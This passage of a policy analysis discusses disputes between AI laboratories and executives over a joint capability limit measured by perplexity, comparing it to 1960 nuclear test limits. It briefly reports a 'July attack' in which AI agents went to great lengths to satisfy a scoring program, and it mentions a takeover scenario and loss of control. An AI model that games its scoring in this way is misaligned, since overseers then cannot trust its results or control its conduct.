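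The July attack makes Kaplan's last objection more important, because the agents went to great lengths to satisfy a scoring program. If reinforcement learning helped cause that behaviour, a limit based on perplexity would encourage more such training. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet check whether reinforcement learning was a cause, because the investigators had no mandate to examine how the behaviour arose.

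In 1960 the Americans proposed a seismic-magnitude limit on nuclear tests that had a similar weakness. But both governments could set off explosions of known size and later use them to correct the conversion from magnitude to kilotons. Developers have no equivalent way to learn which level of perplexity corresponds to a loss of control.

OpenAI and Anthropic are now arguing mainly about measurement. Both have publicly accepted that there should be limits, and Kaplan criticised the measure while supplying data for it. Their interests may still influence which measure each prefers, because a company reaches a limit sooner on a measure where its models score well. Google's disagreement with METR is partly about measurement and may also partly reflect a real difference between two laboratories.

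A better measure would do little to persuade Zuckerberg or Huang, who objected to any joint limit. It isn't clear that they think a catastrophe is less likely than Amodei does, since he gave no probability for the takeover he described and they gave none when they rejected his plan. An executive who feared a catastrophe as much as Amodei does could still oppose a common limit because it might concentrate power in the leading companies.
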